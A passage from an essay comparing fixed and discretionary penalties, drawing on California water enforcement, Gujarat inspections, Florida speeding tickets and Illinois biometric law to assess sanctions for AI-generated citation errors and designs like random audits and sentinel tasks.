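A fixed amount made some cases quicker. During the campaign, the boards sent 332 letters inviting plants to admit their violations and pay the minimum, and staff found this cheaper than starting with a formal complaint. But fixing the amount saves little time when the dispute is over whether a violation occurred. Of the facilities involved, 171 disputed their liability, some because their permits were ambiguous. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties (MMPs) Update* acknowledges that a contested minimum penalty can take as much staff time as a discretionary one.

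The campaign also took staff away from other work. In Los Angeles, the regional board's whole enforcement unit spent months on the backlog, which delayed inspections and responses to complaints. The unit had considered seeking discretionary penalties in at least four cases, but because of the delay it decided to issue minimum penalties instead. A flat penalty can therefore divert the effort of enforcers as well as of the people they regulate. Similarly, a court that had to count every fake citation could have less time to read the real cases.

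The rule was also sometimes far too harsh. A plant that missed all four quarterly reports in a year could owe $30,000, because the penalty for each report kept recurring. Some of the missing reports would only have shown that the plant had discharged nothing. Staff proposed exempting those reports from the minimum penalty and leaving any penalty to the boards' discretion.

Enforcement of the minimum penalty is still incomplete. According to the State Water Resources Control Board's *2024 Water Code Section 13385(o) Enforcement Report*, plants committed 1,428 violations subject to the minimum penalty in 2024. By mid-December 2025, 47% had received some enforcement and 22% were fully resolved. Such violations have fallen by about 37% since 2010, which is consistent with deterrence but does not prove it.

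### What California's regulators did with their discretion

Kang and Silveira studied 228 sewage treatment plants using records from 2000 to 2014 that link each violation to any penalty for it. Plants with similar violations faced very different penalties. Larger plants, plants in richer counties, and plants with several violations in the same quarter were more likely to pay. A plant's earlier violations made no clear difference.

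These differences could reflect good judgment or arbitrary treatment. To separate the two, Kang and Silveira built a model in which each plant knows how expensive compliance is for it, while the regulator knows only the likely range. The regulator chooses penalties to minimize the sum of three costs:

**perceived harm from violations + ψ × penalties + plants' compliance costs**

Here ψ (psi) is what it costs the regulator to impose one more dollar of penalty, including political trouble as well as staff time. A plant reduces its violations until avoiding one more would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties. Kang and Silveira estimated the unknown quantities as follows:

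1. They used the number of violations to estimate how negligent the plants were before and after 2006. Around then, a new database and a statewide enforcement office had made penalties more likely.
2. They assumed that the plants' costs had not changed, so a plant in the middle of the ranking before 2006 should have had similar costs to one in the middle afterwards. How far violations fell as penalties rose therefore revealed how expensive compliance was.
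3. They assumed that regulators had chosen the penalties that best served their own aims, and worked out what those aims must have been.

For the typical plant, the regulator behaved as if a violation did about $3,600 of harm and each extra dollar of penalty cost 87 cents to impose. That implied cost fell to 20 cents after 2006. The boards' recorded staff costs averaged only 1.5 cents per dollar of penalty, so most of the regulators' reluctance to punish must have had other causes. The model cannot show whether these causes were legitimate concerns, political pressure or a lack of dedication.

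Kang and Silveira then predicted what would happen if every plant faced a regulator with median preferences. The predicted differences in penalties between plants were only 11% smaller, a change that was not statistically significant. Most of the variation seems to come from differences in plants' compliance costs, which the regulators appear to have taken into account.

They also simulated two restrictions on discretion, along with a regulator who cares a great deal about pollution and can punish at little cost:

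| Simulated change | Violations | Average penalties |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty schedule for all plants | 6% lower | 1% higher |
| A fixed price per violation, which can differ between plants | 6% lower | 16% higher |
| A regulator who cares greatly about pollution | 51% lower | 77% higher |

Oregon's penalties for fabricated citations combine the first two restrictions, since every lawyer faces the same rates and each further error adds the same amount. Both restrictions slightly reduced violations in the model, so they are not obviously bad. Kang and Silveira still favour discretion. With one schedule for everyone, violations would have risen at large plants and at those that pose a high threat to water quality. With a fixed price per violation, penalties would have to be 10% higher to keep violations at their actual level.

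A fixed price is less efficient here because the regulators' actual penalties per violation rose with the number of violations. Plants with one or two violations paid relatively little, while those with many had a strong reason to improve. In *Doiban*, the Oregon court's $10,000 cap instead lowered the average charge per error as errors increased.

The model favours discretion by assuming that regulators choose the best penalties by their own standards, so any restriction must leave them worse off by those standards. It can show how large the loss is, but not whether the standards are good. In the table's last row, violations fall by half. Kang and Silveira treat this as an upper limit on how many violations could be due to regulators' private interests, and warn that it rests on extreme assumptions.

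They also estimated that regulators saw violations in richer counties as 47% more harmful than those elsewhere. They suggest the boards were reflecting what local residents wanted, but someone living beside a polluted river in a poor county could reasonably call the difference unequal protection.

The changes around 2006 may have achieved more than either restriction would have. Average violations per plant fell by about a fifth, from 1.39 to 1.10 a quarter. Drought and plant upgrades complicate the comparison, but the improvement remained after Kang and Silveira adjusted for them. Making violations easier to punish seems to have mattered more than who chose the penalty amount.

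### Choosing where to inspect in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat provides evidence on discretion over which plants to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received extra, randomly assigned inspections, while the regulator continued as usual at the other 479. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year.

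The programme more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance improved only slightly. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that most plants already had the equipment to reduce their emissions sharply, if they used it. But the regulator usually punished only the worst polluters, and it already knew about many of them, so the extra inspections did not make punishment much more likely.

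Duflo and colleagues then used a model to compare the inspections the regulator chose with random ones. Half of the plants received fewer than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, the chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This comparison was simulated because the experiment randomized only the additional visits.

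The regulator achieved this even though it had poor information about each plant's pollution. So an enforcer's judgment can be useful even when the enforcer doesn't know exactly who is breaking the rules. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, one of which is misrepresented, and a judge has time to read two. She has a 10% chance of finding the error if she picks at random, and a 40% chance if she can first narrow the search to five cases that include the misrepresented one.

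Enforcers who choose what to check based on suspicion will seldom find errors where they expect none. A respected firm could misstate cases for years if judges read closely only when they recognize a lawyer's name from an earlier sanction. Random checks catch fewer errors for the same effort, but enforcers can use them to test whether their suspicions are right.

### Police discretion over speeding tickets

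Speeding tickets in Florida cluster just below steps in the fines, as they did in Germany, but in Florida police officers, not drivers, cause the clusters. The fine jumps at 10 miles per hour over the limit, so a lenient officer can write down 9 for a driver who was going faster. If the tickets showed drivers' true speeds, there would be no reason for so many to be at exactly 9.

Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples*, used this cluster to measure leniency in the Florida Highway Patrol. Black and Hispanic drivers were less likely than white drivers to get the reduction. Differences in speed or previous tickets did not explain the gap, according to UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing*. Each officer writes hundreds of similar tickets, so Goncalves and Mello could estimate how much each officer discriminated. In the 2018 draft, 40% of officers accounted for all of the discrimination.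 The American Economic Association (2021), describing the published version, put the share of officers who discriminated at nearly half.

According to EconoFact, minority drivers are also more likely to meet officers who show no leniency to anyone, so some of their disadvantage would remain even if each officer treated all drivers alike. Goncalves and Mello found that reassigning officers across areas based on their leniency could reduce the overall gap. If officers had to record drivers' true speeds, the gap in speed reductions would disappear, but officers would still decide whom to stop.

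Nobody could run the same test on judges who sanction lawyers for AI errors. American courts decide only a few hundred such cases a year, spread over many judges, and the briefs differ from one another much more than speeding offences do. A judge could be consistently harsher towards solo lawyers than towards large firms, and there would be too few cases to prove it.

In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Goncalves and Mello found that officers' discretion made the roads less safe, even though it let officers save harsh fines for the drivers who most needed them. They compared drivers who met harsh and lenient officers, and found that harsher fines reduced later traffic offences and crashes. They then estimated that drivers would have reoffended less often if officers had had no discretion.

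About half of this loss of safety arose because officers gave harsh fines to the drivers who responded to them least. The officers seemed to prefer punishing people who were likely to reoffend, and those people were also the hardest to deter. Even when officers correctly identify the more dangerous drivers, fining them harshly can prevent fewer offenses than fining others. Suppose a harsh fine lowers a habitual speeder's chance of reoffending from 60% to 58%, and an occasional speeder's from 30% to 20%. Harsh fines would then stop two of every 100 habitual speeders from reoffending, compared with ten of every 100 occasional speeders.

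*Should the Punishment Fit the Crime*, an earlier draft by Goncalves and Mello (2022), estimated that a different allocation of fines could reduce reoffending by up to 7%. But reoffending is only one measure of a punishment. Harsh fines for habitual speeders may be fairer and may deter others who hear about them. The effect of a larger fine also seems to vary, since Dušek and Traxler found that it had little additional effect on drivers caught by speed cameras.

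Courts reserve their harshest sanctions over AI errors for lawyers who mislead them or repeat the errors, which resembles what the officers did. These lawyers may deserve the harsher sanctions, but an embarrassed first offender might respond more strongly to the same fine. No one has compared how often lawyers repeat their errors after lenient and severe sanctions.

### When is judgment worth its cost?

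The three cases support discretion when the enforcer knows something relevant that a rule cannot include and uses it for the purpose the public wants. Gujarat's inspectors knew roughly where the worst pollution was and looked there. Florida's officers probably knew something about who would reoffend, but used it in a way that made the roads less safe. California's regulators seem to have known which plants found compliance expensive, but their own aims may have led them to allow a good deal of avoidable pollution.

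*Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment*, a theoretical article, gives another reason for tailoring penalties. The same sanction affects people differently, so it can deter some too much and others too little. A $500 fine is 20 minutes' work for a lawyer who charges $1,500 an hour and 100 minutes' work for one who charges $300. The article shows that combining penalties whose effects vary in opposite ways can help. A compulsory six-hour course would cost the first lawyer $9,000 in lost billing and the second $1,800. Adding one to a fixed fine can therefore reduce some of the fine's unfairness without having a judge assess each lawyer's means.

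A fixed penalty works better than discretion when violations are similar and easy to establish, and when discretionary penalties would vary more with the enforcer's preferences than with the facts. Speeding is a good example, because two drivers at the same speed on the same road differ in few ways that should affect the fine. Citing a nonexistent case is nearly as simple. But California's experience suggests that a fixed penalty also needs an enforcer with the time to apply it, or violations will go unpunished while they wait in a backlog.

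Discretion can distort checking too. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) models people, such as doctors and officials, who know that a court may later judge their decisions. They also know that the court can verify only part of the information they relied on. Even well-intentioned people then give too much weight to the verifiable part. Similarly, a lawyer who expects a judge to ask about verification may prefer a database report, which is easy to produce in court, over an hour of careful reading that leaves no record.

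### What judges know about a lawyer's errors

Judges know much less about lawyers than California's water boards know about sewage plants. The boards deal with the same plants for years, receive regular reports from them, and inspected 86% of the plants Kang and Silveira studied at least once a year. A judge may see a lawyer in only one case, and learns about the lawyer's workload, access to databases or usual way of working mostly from the lawyer, who has an incentive to plead hardship. Judges therefore largely lack the kind of knowledge about compliance costs that seems to explain most of the variation in California's penalties.

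A supervising partner or an employer can more easily tell a careful person's rare mistake from a habit of carelessness, because they also see how that person checks drafts that contain no errors.

But judges do know useful things about the errors themselves. In *Farris*, for example, the Sixth Circuit could recognize misstatements of its own decisions. A judge can also tell whether a misrepresented case was central to the argument or supported a point that nobody disputed. Both errors would cost the same under a penalty schedule, even though only the first could have changed the outcome.

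That knowledge is more useful for finding subtle errors and assessing their harm than for choosing between a $2,000 and a $3,000 fine for a fake case. Using it also takes time, which the court in *Doiban* did not spend on the misstated holdings. A fixed charge for fabricated citations could free some of that time if lawyers paid without a dispute. If they contested the count, the judge could become too busy with the fixed penalties to pursue the cases that needed judgment, like the enforcement staff in Los Angeles.

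## What counts as one violation in privacy and AI law

A flat penalty requires a definition of one violation as well as a dollar amount. Oregon's judges fine lawyers for each fabricated citation and each false quotation, but if a brief cites the same fake case in five places, the fine could be $500 or $2,500, depending on whether the judge counts the case once or five times. When an AI system repeats one mistake thousands of times, the way violations are counted can change the total far more than any plausible change in the amount per violation.

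Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to write to customers, and a fault makes the system give the wrong deadline for appealing a refused claim. It sends four letters to each of 2,500 customers, 10,000 in all, and every letter states the deadline twice. Before using the system, the insurer could have paid $5,000 for a test that catches such a fault half the time. If the chance of the fault was 2% and the regulator was certain to find it, the test would have lowered the chance of a penalty by one percentage point. The table shows what the insurer owes at $1,000 per violation and how much the test would have been worth to it.

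| Unit | Violations | Total penalty | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong statement | 20,000 | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Each letter | 10,000 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Each customer | 2,500 | $2.5 million | $25,000 |
| Each faulty system | 1 | $1,000 | $10 |

The insurer would pay for the test under any of the first three counts but not the last. If the regulator counted faulty systems, it would have to charge more than $500,000 for each one to make the test worthwhile.

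Under Polinsky and Shavell's benchmark, the total penalty should rise with the harm. A customer can miss the appeal deadline only once, however many letters repeat the error, so counting one violation per customer fits best here. But once every customer has received a wrong letter, the insurer owes nothing more for leaving the fault in place.

### Fingerprint scans in Illinois

Illinois courts and legislators have fought over this choice under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will use it, and obtain a written release. People can sue a company that breaks these rules for $1,000 per violation if it was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for their actual loss if that is larger. The money goes to the people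 who sue rather than to the state, but the fixed sums work much like a flat penalty because nobody has to prove a loss to collect them.

The leading case on how to count violations is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees had to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use the company's computers. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018. White Castle argued that any violation had happened in 2008, with her first scan under the new law, so she had sued too late. How violations were counted therefore determined both whether she could sue and how much she could claim.

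The judges held, four to three, that each scan was a separate violation, as was each transmission of a scan to the outside company that verified it. White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee. At one negligent violation per employee, the total would have been $9.5 million.

The majority relied mainly on the act's wording, but it also quoted a practical argument from the federal appeals court that had referred the question. That court said companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if violations after the first had no legal consequences. The dissenting judges answered that an employee loses control of a fingerprint only once, so later scans do no further harm. They added that employees would gain by waiting to sue while the scans accumulated.

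Both sides had a point. Counting each scan as a violation gives a company a strong reason to stop, but it also gives the people best placed to report the violations a financial reason to keep quiet. If opposing parties in court received $500 for each fake citation, they might similarly wait for a second bad brief before reporting the first.

White Castle was never likely to owe the full $17 billion. The majority noted that damages under the act are discretionary, and that a trial judge could choose a sum that deters violations without destroying the business. According to *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, White Castle settled for $968 per class member, or roughly $10 million in all. The amount per person is close to the damages for one negligent violation.

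The same ruling on discretion helped the railway company BNSF, which had scanned drivers' fingerprints at its gates. A jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, and the judge awarded $5,000 for each, $228 million in total. After *Cothron*, the judge ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,645 per violation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* changed what counts as one violation in August 2024 but left the damages for each violation unchanged. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which the person can recover at most once. Repeated disclosures count as one violation only if they also go to the same recipient. Someone who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 working days could previously have claimed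 $1 million for negligent collection, but can now claim at most $1,000.

In April 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois applied the 2024 amendment's new count to pending cases. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the judges treated the amendment as a change to the remedy because it left the consent rules unchanged. The judges also described the statutory sums as maximums. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree about pending cases.

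Total penalties can still be large when the law counts people instead of scans. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reported that a class action against Apple could go ahead after the company lost an attempt to appeal. At $5,000 per violation, a $32.5 billion penalty would require 6.5 million violations, which is possible for a feature on a popular phone even if each user counts only once.

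The amendment also brought back the problem that worried the majority, because a company that has already scanned all its employees without consent adds nothing to the damages by continuing. Scanning a new employee without consent is still a new violation, however, and a court can order the company to stop.

### AI laws in Texas, the EU and California

Texas, the European Union and California each combine fixed and discretionary penalties for AI differently. It is unclear whether any authority has yet imposed a fine under these laws, so this comparison is based only on their wording.

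The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly bans deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

The penalty range for curable violations is narrow enough to be nearly flat, and the minimums prevent a judge from imposing only a token sum. But the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, and cannot sue if the company does so and confirms it in writing. A company that expects to cure any violation in time risks little by not looking for it beforehand. The grace period under Rule 11 has the same effect on lawyers who file unchecked briefs.

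The total penalty in Texas still depends on what counts as one violation. If a banned chatbot encouraged self-harm in 10,000 conversations, a court that counted the system as one incurable violation would impose $80,000 to $200,000. Counting each conversation would raise that to between $800 million and $2 billion. Counting the system seems more natural, because the ban applies to developing or deploying it. The daily charge would then make delay expensive, as counting scans did in Illinois, but without multiplying the penalty by every use.

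Article 99 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2025, although some of the duties it enforces start later. It sets only maximum fines:

- **Banned practices:** €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.
- **Most other duties:** €15 million or 3%.
- **Misleading information given to authorities:** €7.5 million or 1%.

The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small firms. Within these limits, national authorities must weigh the circumstances of each case, including how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate, what the company did to reduce the harm, and how well it cooperated. They must also consider how many people were affected, so an authority can treat 10,000 harmful outputs as one violation and still impose a larger fine than it would for ten. Because of this discretion, a company cannot work out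 in advance how much the ten-thousandth output will add to its fine.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers the largest developers of the most advanced models. They must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. The natural unit of violation is a missing document, an unreported incident or a false statement, rather than an output or an affected person.

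| Law | Unit | What is fixed | What remains discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, since 2024 | Person, type of data and method | $1,000 or $5,000 as a maximum, unless the actual loss is larger | Whether to award damages, and how much |
| Texas | Violation, or day if it continues | Minimum and maximum | Amount within the range, and whether the violation was curable |
| EU | Infringement | Maximum | Amount, after weighing listed factors |
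| California | Violation of a reporting, publication or compliance duty | Maximum of $1 million | Amount, according to severity |

California's law covers both obvious and subtle failures. Anyone can see that a developer has not published its framework, but finding a misleading statement about a model's risks takes expert judgment. Both failures carry the same maximum penalty, and within that limit a court can impose a larger penalty for the misleading statement if it is more serious. As with misrepresented authority, this discretion helps only if someone notices the misleading statement.

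### One fake reference in a scientific paper

Some scientific venues avoid the counting problem by imposing the same penalty for one fake reference as for twenty. In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit clearly unchecked AI output. The announcement listed hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments as examples of sufficient evidence (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them.

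ArXiv's practice is a little milder than its announcement. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and that only some must submit peer-reviewed work first, typically for three papers. Co-authors usually share responsibility, so one fake reference in a paper by five people can lead to five one-year bans. ArXiv would leave a collaboration of thousands to find and punish the person responsible itself.

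Conferences generally reject the paper rather than penalize its authors directly. After accepting papers for 2026, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 of them because they cited work that does not exist. Software flagged suspicious references and senior reviewers confirmed each one. The authors can resubmit through the normal process. ICLR, a machine learning conference, also adopted a policy of rejecting any 2026 paper with hallucinated references. Researchers who include such references when reviewing someone else's work risk having their own papers rejected.

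NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, was more hesitant. An outside analysis found that at least 53 papers from its 2025 conference had at least one hallucinated reference. Fortune (2026) noted that under academic norms even one is, in principle, grounds for rejection, but the NeurIPS board replied that such errors did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. NeurIPS has since told authors submitting to its 2026 datasets track that they must verify their citations.

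In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) argued that the number of fake references should not matter, because even one shows that the authors had not made time to check. She also described a friend who gave a chatbot a correct list of references to format just before a deadline, and the chatbot added a paper that does not exist. The fake reference showed that nobody had checked the final list, but it was poor evidence about the rest of the work. ArXiv's stated reason for its ban, that nothing in a paper with one such error can be trusted, would be too strong in that case.

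### After the first error

An all-or-nothing rule has the same weakness as Oregon's single $500 fines for people without lawyers. An author gains little by removing one fake reference if others remain. Under a per-error charge, each removal would save the same amount.

This weakness matters less as AI improves. If a draft rarely contains more than one fake reference, few authors have to decide whether to remove a second, and the rule works much like a very large penalty for each error.

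The severity of a ban also varies with the author. Losing a year is serious for someone who posts ten papers a year and almost nothing for someone who will never write another. Even for the prolific author, the expected penalty may be modest. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025, of which moderators and journals caught only a fraction. If arXiv spotted one offender in 20, the expected loss from a one-year ban would be about 18 days. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale.

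An all-or-nothing rule saves the enforcer work, because a moderator can stop reading after confirming one fake reference. By contrast, the Oregon court in *Doiban* had to count 24 errors before applying its cap. But a moderator who stops at the first fake won't learn whether the paper also misdescribes its real sources.

The rules do address misdescribed sources. ACL requires authors to confirm that every source is relevant as well as real, arXiv holds them responsible for misleading content, and ICLR bars false claims and misrepresentations. In practice, the penalties are much narrower. ACL's mass rejection was for nonexistent references, arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", and ICLR acts only when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. Such caution makes sense when someone can lose a publication or a year's access over one error. But evidence that a citation slightly overstates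 a paper's findings will rarely meet such a standard, so a harsher penalty can cover fewer kinds of error.

Authors can therefore stay safe easily by using a tool that cites only real papers. Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from specialized academic search tools and found that such tools almost never invent sources, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. The remaining errors were small mistakes in reference details and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

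## Penalty designs that reward checking for subtle errors

When drafting tools cite only real sources, a penalty for fake references gives people little reason to check. Enforcers then need another way to make reading the sources worthwhile. Several penalty designs could do this, but the case for most of them is still theoretical because few have a track record with AI errors.

### Random deep audits

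In a random deep audit, the court picks a few cited sources at random, reads them in full and compares them with the sentences that cite them. Lawyers know the fines and how many sources the court will read, but not which ones. A lawyer who only confirms that every cited case exists could still be fined for misdescribing one.

Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and a court clerk reads two at random, so each case has a 10% chance of being checked. If a misrepresented authority does $400 of harm, dividing the harm by the chance of detection gives a fine of $4,000. If the clerk recognizes only 80% of the misrepresentations in the cases read, the chance of detection falls to 8% and the fine rises to $5,000.

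A lawyer who misrepresents three of the 20 cases would pay $1,200 on average at the $4,000 rate, which equals the harm. But the actual fine depends heavily on luck. The lawyer has a 72% chance of paying nothing, a 27% chance of paying $4,000 and a 2% chance of paying $8,000.

The court could instead read the other 18 cases whenever one of the first two is wrong. The lawyer with three errors would have a 28% chance of paying for all of them. At $4,000 per error, the expected fine would be about $3,400, so the court could lower the rate to about $1,400 per error and this lawyer's expected fine would still roughly equal the harm. But a lawyer with only one misrepresented case would face an expected fine of $140.

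At 20 minutes a case, reading two of a brief's 20 cases takes 40 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for all of them. A court without 40 minutes for every brief might audit one brief in ten. The chance of detection would then fall to 1%, and the matching fine would be $40,000, which many lawyers could not pay.

Software could help the clerk choose which citations to check. In one of Demir's tests, an AI model picked the wrong holding for 18% of citations. That share fell to 9% when the model's answer was accepted only if a second, cheaper model agreed. This required more human review, since the share of items sent to a person even though the right answer was available rose from 3% to 13%. A court could send a clerk the citations on which two models disagree. But lawyers could run the same models before filing and read only the cases the software flags, so the court would still need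 to draw some citations at random.

Random audits would also measure how common citation errors are. If clerks read two citations from each of 500 briefs and found 40 errors, the estimated error rate would be 4%, give or take roughly one percentage point.

Audits are less useful against the incentive collapse that accurate AI causes, because accurate AI also leaves auditors fewer errors to find. In the example, the expected cost of leaving a citation unread falls from $20 when one citation in 20 is wrong to $2 when one in 200 is.

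### Sentinel tasks

An employer can avoid this problem by planting errors. In the mechanism that Yin and colleagues propose, the employer randomly turns a small share of tasks into sentinel tasks and makes the AI give a wrong answer on each. The worker earns a bonus for correcting a sentinel task and nothing extra for getting an ordinary task right. The worker chooses how hard to check before knowing which kind of task it is, and stops adding effort when:

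**ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)**

- **ρ** (rho) is the share of tasks that are sentinels.
- **b** is the bonus for a corrected sentinel, and **μ(b)** is what that bonus is worth to the worker. For someone indifferent to risk, μ(b) is simply b.
- **e** is the worker's effort. As in the flat-penalty model, **q′(e)** is what a little more of it adds to the chance of catching an error, and **c′(e)** is what it costs.

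The AI's error rate, *p*, does not appear, because the AI is always wrong on a sentinel task and the employer decides how often those tasks occur. The worker therefore has as much reason to check when the AI errs once in 20,000 tasks as when it errs once in 20.

Suppose a reviewer's effort costs $5 × *e*² per document, where *e* is the share of errors caught, so complete checking costs $5. With sentinels in 5% of documents and a $160 bonus for each one caught, the reviewer chooses to catch 80% of errors, and the firm pays an average of $6.40 per document in bonuses. To get the same effort by paying for correct documents instead, the firm would have to offer $160 for each one at an AI error rate of 5%, and $1,600 at 0.5%.

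Someone has to make the sentinels, and time spent on them produces no usable work. Yin and colleagues derived the share of sentinels that gives the most precise results for data labelling on a fixed budget. In their simplest version, with a base payment of 1 and complete checking that costs the worker 0.5, the best share is about 24% for a bonus of 3 and about 9% for a bonus of 10. An employer that pays small bonuses may therefore have to plant errors in a lot of the work.

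The supporting experiments used simulated workers. On survey data, the full method, which also chooses which items to label, reached the same precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money. It also did better than they did when the simulated workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort. These results show that the method tolerates some wrong assumptions, but the experiments did not test how real reviewers would behave.

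#### When reviewers recognize the sentinels

If reviewers can tell sentinel tasks from ordinary ones before checking, they can work hard on the sentinels and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues show that the mechanism still works when reviewers can partly recognize sentinels. A reviewer's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. In the example, if that belief falls from 5% to 4%, effort drops from 0.8 to 0.64. If it falls to zero, the reviewer has no incentive to check ordinary tasks.

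Planted errors are hardest to recognize as planted when they are mistakes that the AI really made and a person later corrected, because they look like any other AI mistake. But an employer may not have enough of these. Invented errors are easier to produce in large numbers, although clumsy ones stand out. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two.

The type of planted error matters as much as the disguise. If a law firm planted only nonexistent cases, its reviewers would learn to run every citation through a database, and the sentinels would cause the same displacement as a fine for fabricated citations. To reward reviewers for reading the cases, the firm has to plant citations to real cases with wrong descriptions. Yin and colleagues' framework allows larger bonuses or more frequent sentinels for harder tasks. Very subtle errors make poor sentinels, however, because a careful reviewer may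 lose the bonus by reasonably accepting a description that only slightly overstates a holding.

#### Where planted errors are safe

Sentinels work well in data labelling because the employer controls the AI's suggestions, knows the right answers and can discard the planted items afterwards. A law firm could use them in much the same way in internal drafts or briefs from closed cases.

A court, however, cannot plant errors to test reviewers, because it does not control the lawyer's draft. If the firm or its software supplier planted one and the reviewer missed it, the firm might file a false statement of law. A firm that tests reviewers on live drafts would therefore have to record each planted error and remove it before filing.

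Judges could still use the results. The *Mattox* factors include whether a firm has working safeguards, and a record of reviewers regularly catching most planted misrepresentations is better evidence of that than a written AI policy. Judges would have to watch for firms that plant easy errors to get a good score.

### Duties to read and verify

Courts can also regulate the checking itself. In *Ringo*, the Oregon court made a lawyer certify that counsel had read every cited source. Other courts are adding similar duties to their general rules, though most require verification without mentioning reading.

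The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, posted its rule on 20 November 2026. According to Henderson, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, the court can punish violations by treating the affected argument as waived, striking the document, or affirming or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose monetary sanctions or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees. A lawyer could arguably comply by confirming that an authority exists without checking what it decided, so the rule's effect on subtle errors will depend on how the judges read "verified".

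Florida's Supreme Court has already adopted a similar duty. Its rules also apply to people without lawyers, as LaGrone (2026) reported in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*. Lawyers do not have to make a separate statement, because their signature on a pleading represents that they verified the authorities, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*.

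California's proposal goes furthest in addressing subtle errors. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to rule 3.3, on candour towards courts, saying that lawyers must ensure no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". A lawyer cannot rule out the last two without reading the source. But California treats such comments as guidance on the rules, not as a separate basis for discipline. The proposal is still a draft. A second round of public comment closed in August 2026, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists another that runs until 12 January 2027.

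The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is narrower, targeting fabricated citations, quotations and holdings. Crediting a real case with a ruling it never made would break this rule, but overstating a real ruling probably would not, because an official comment excludes disputes over how to interpret existing authorities. The companion rule for appeals also covers fabricated citations to the trial record, so it would apply to invented testimony like that in the New Mexico murder appeal.

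The Texas proposal would also make scaled-up fines harder to justify. It requires any sanction to be "proportionate to the violation found", whereas under random audits, the fine for a $400 error is $4,000 because similar errors usually go undetected. The proposal's list of available sanctions includes costs and attorney fees but not fines, although the wording does not clearly exclude them. The court expected the changes to take effect on 1 October 2026, but their current status is unclear. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Rules Advisories* show no final approval up to 4 September, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

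#### Does signing a certificate change anything?

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that certificates add almost nothing to Rule 11, because a lawyer who recklessly files unchecked citations already violates it. That is largely right about detection, since a court still cannot see whether anyone read the cases. But a specific certificate can change what the court can establish. If a lawyer certifies having read a case but never opened it, that is a lie rather than a mistaken reading, which could matter under the Second Circuit's bad-faith test.

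A court could make the certificate easier to check by requiring the lawyer who signs it to quote, for each citation, the passage that supports the point. A clerk could confirm the quotation with a word search and compare it with the brief in a minute or two. The lawyer would have to find the passage, which is most of the work of checking. But an AI tool could find it too, and a passage taken out of context might still look convincing.

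#### Filing copies of the cases

An article in National Law Review proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would match the copies to the citations and reject any filing with a case missing. This could burden lawyers and court systems, though lawyers are already supposed to open these cases and can download each one as they go. The article cites no court that has adopted the idea.

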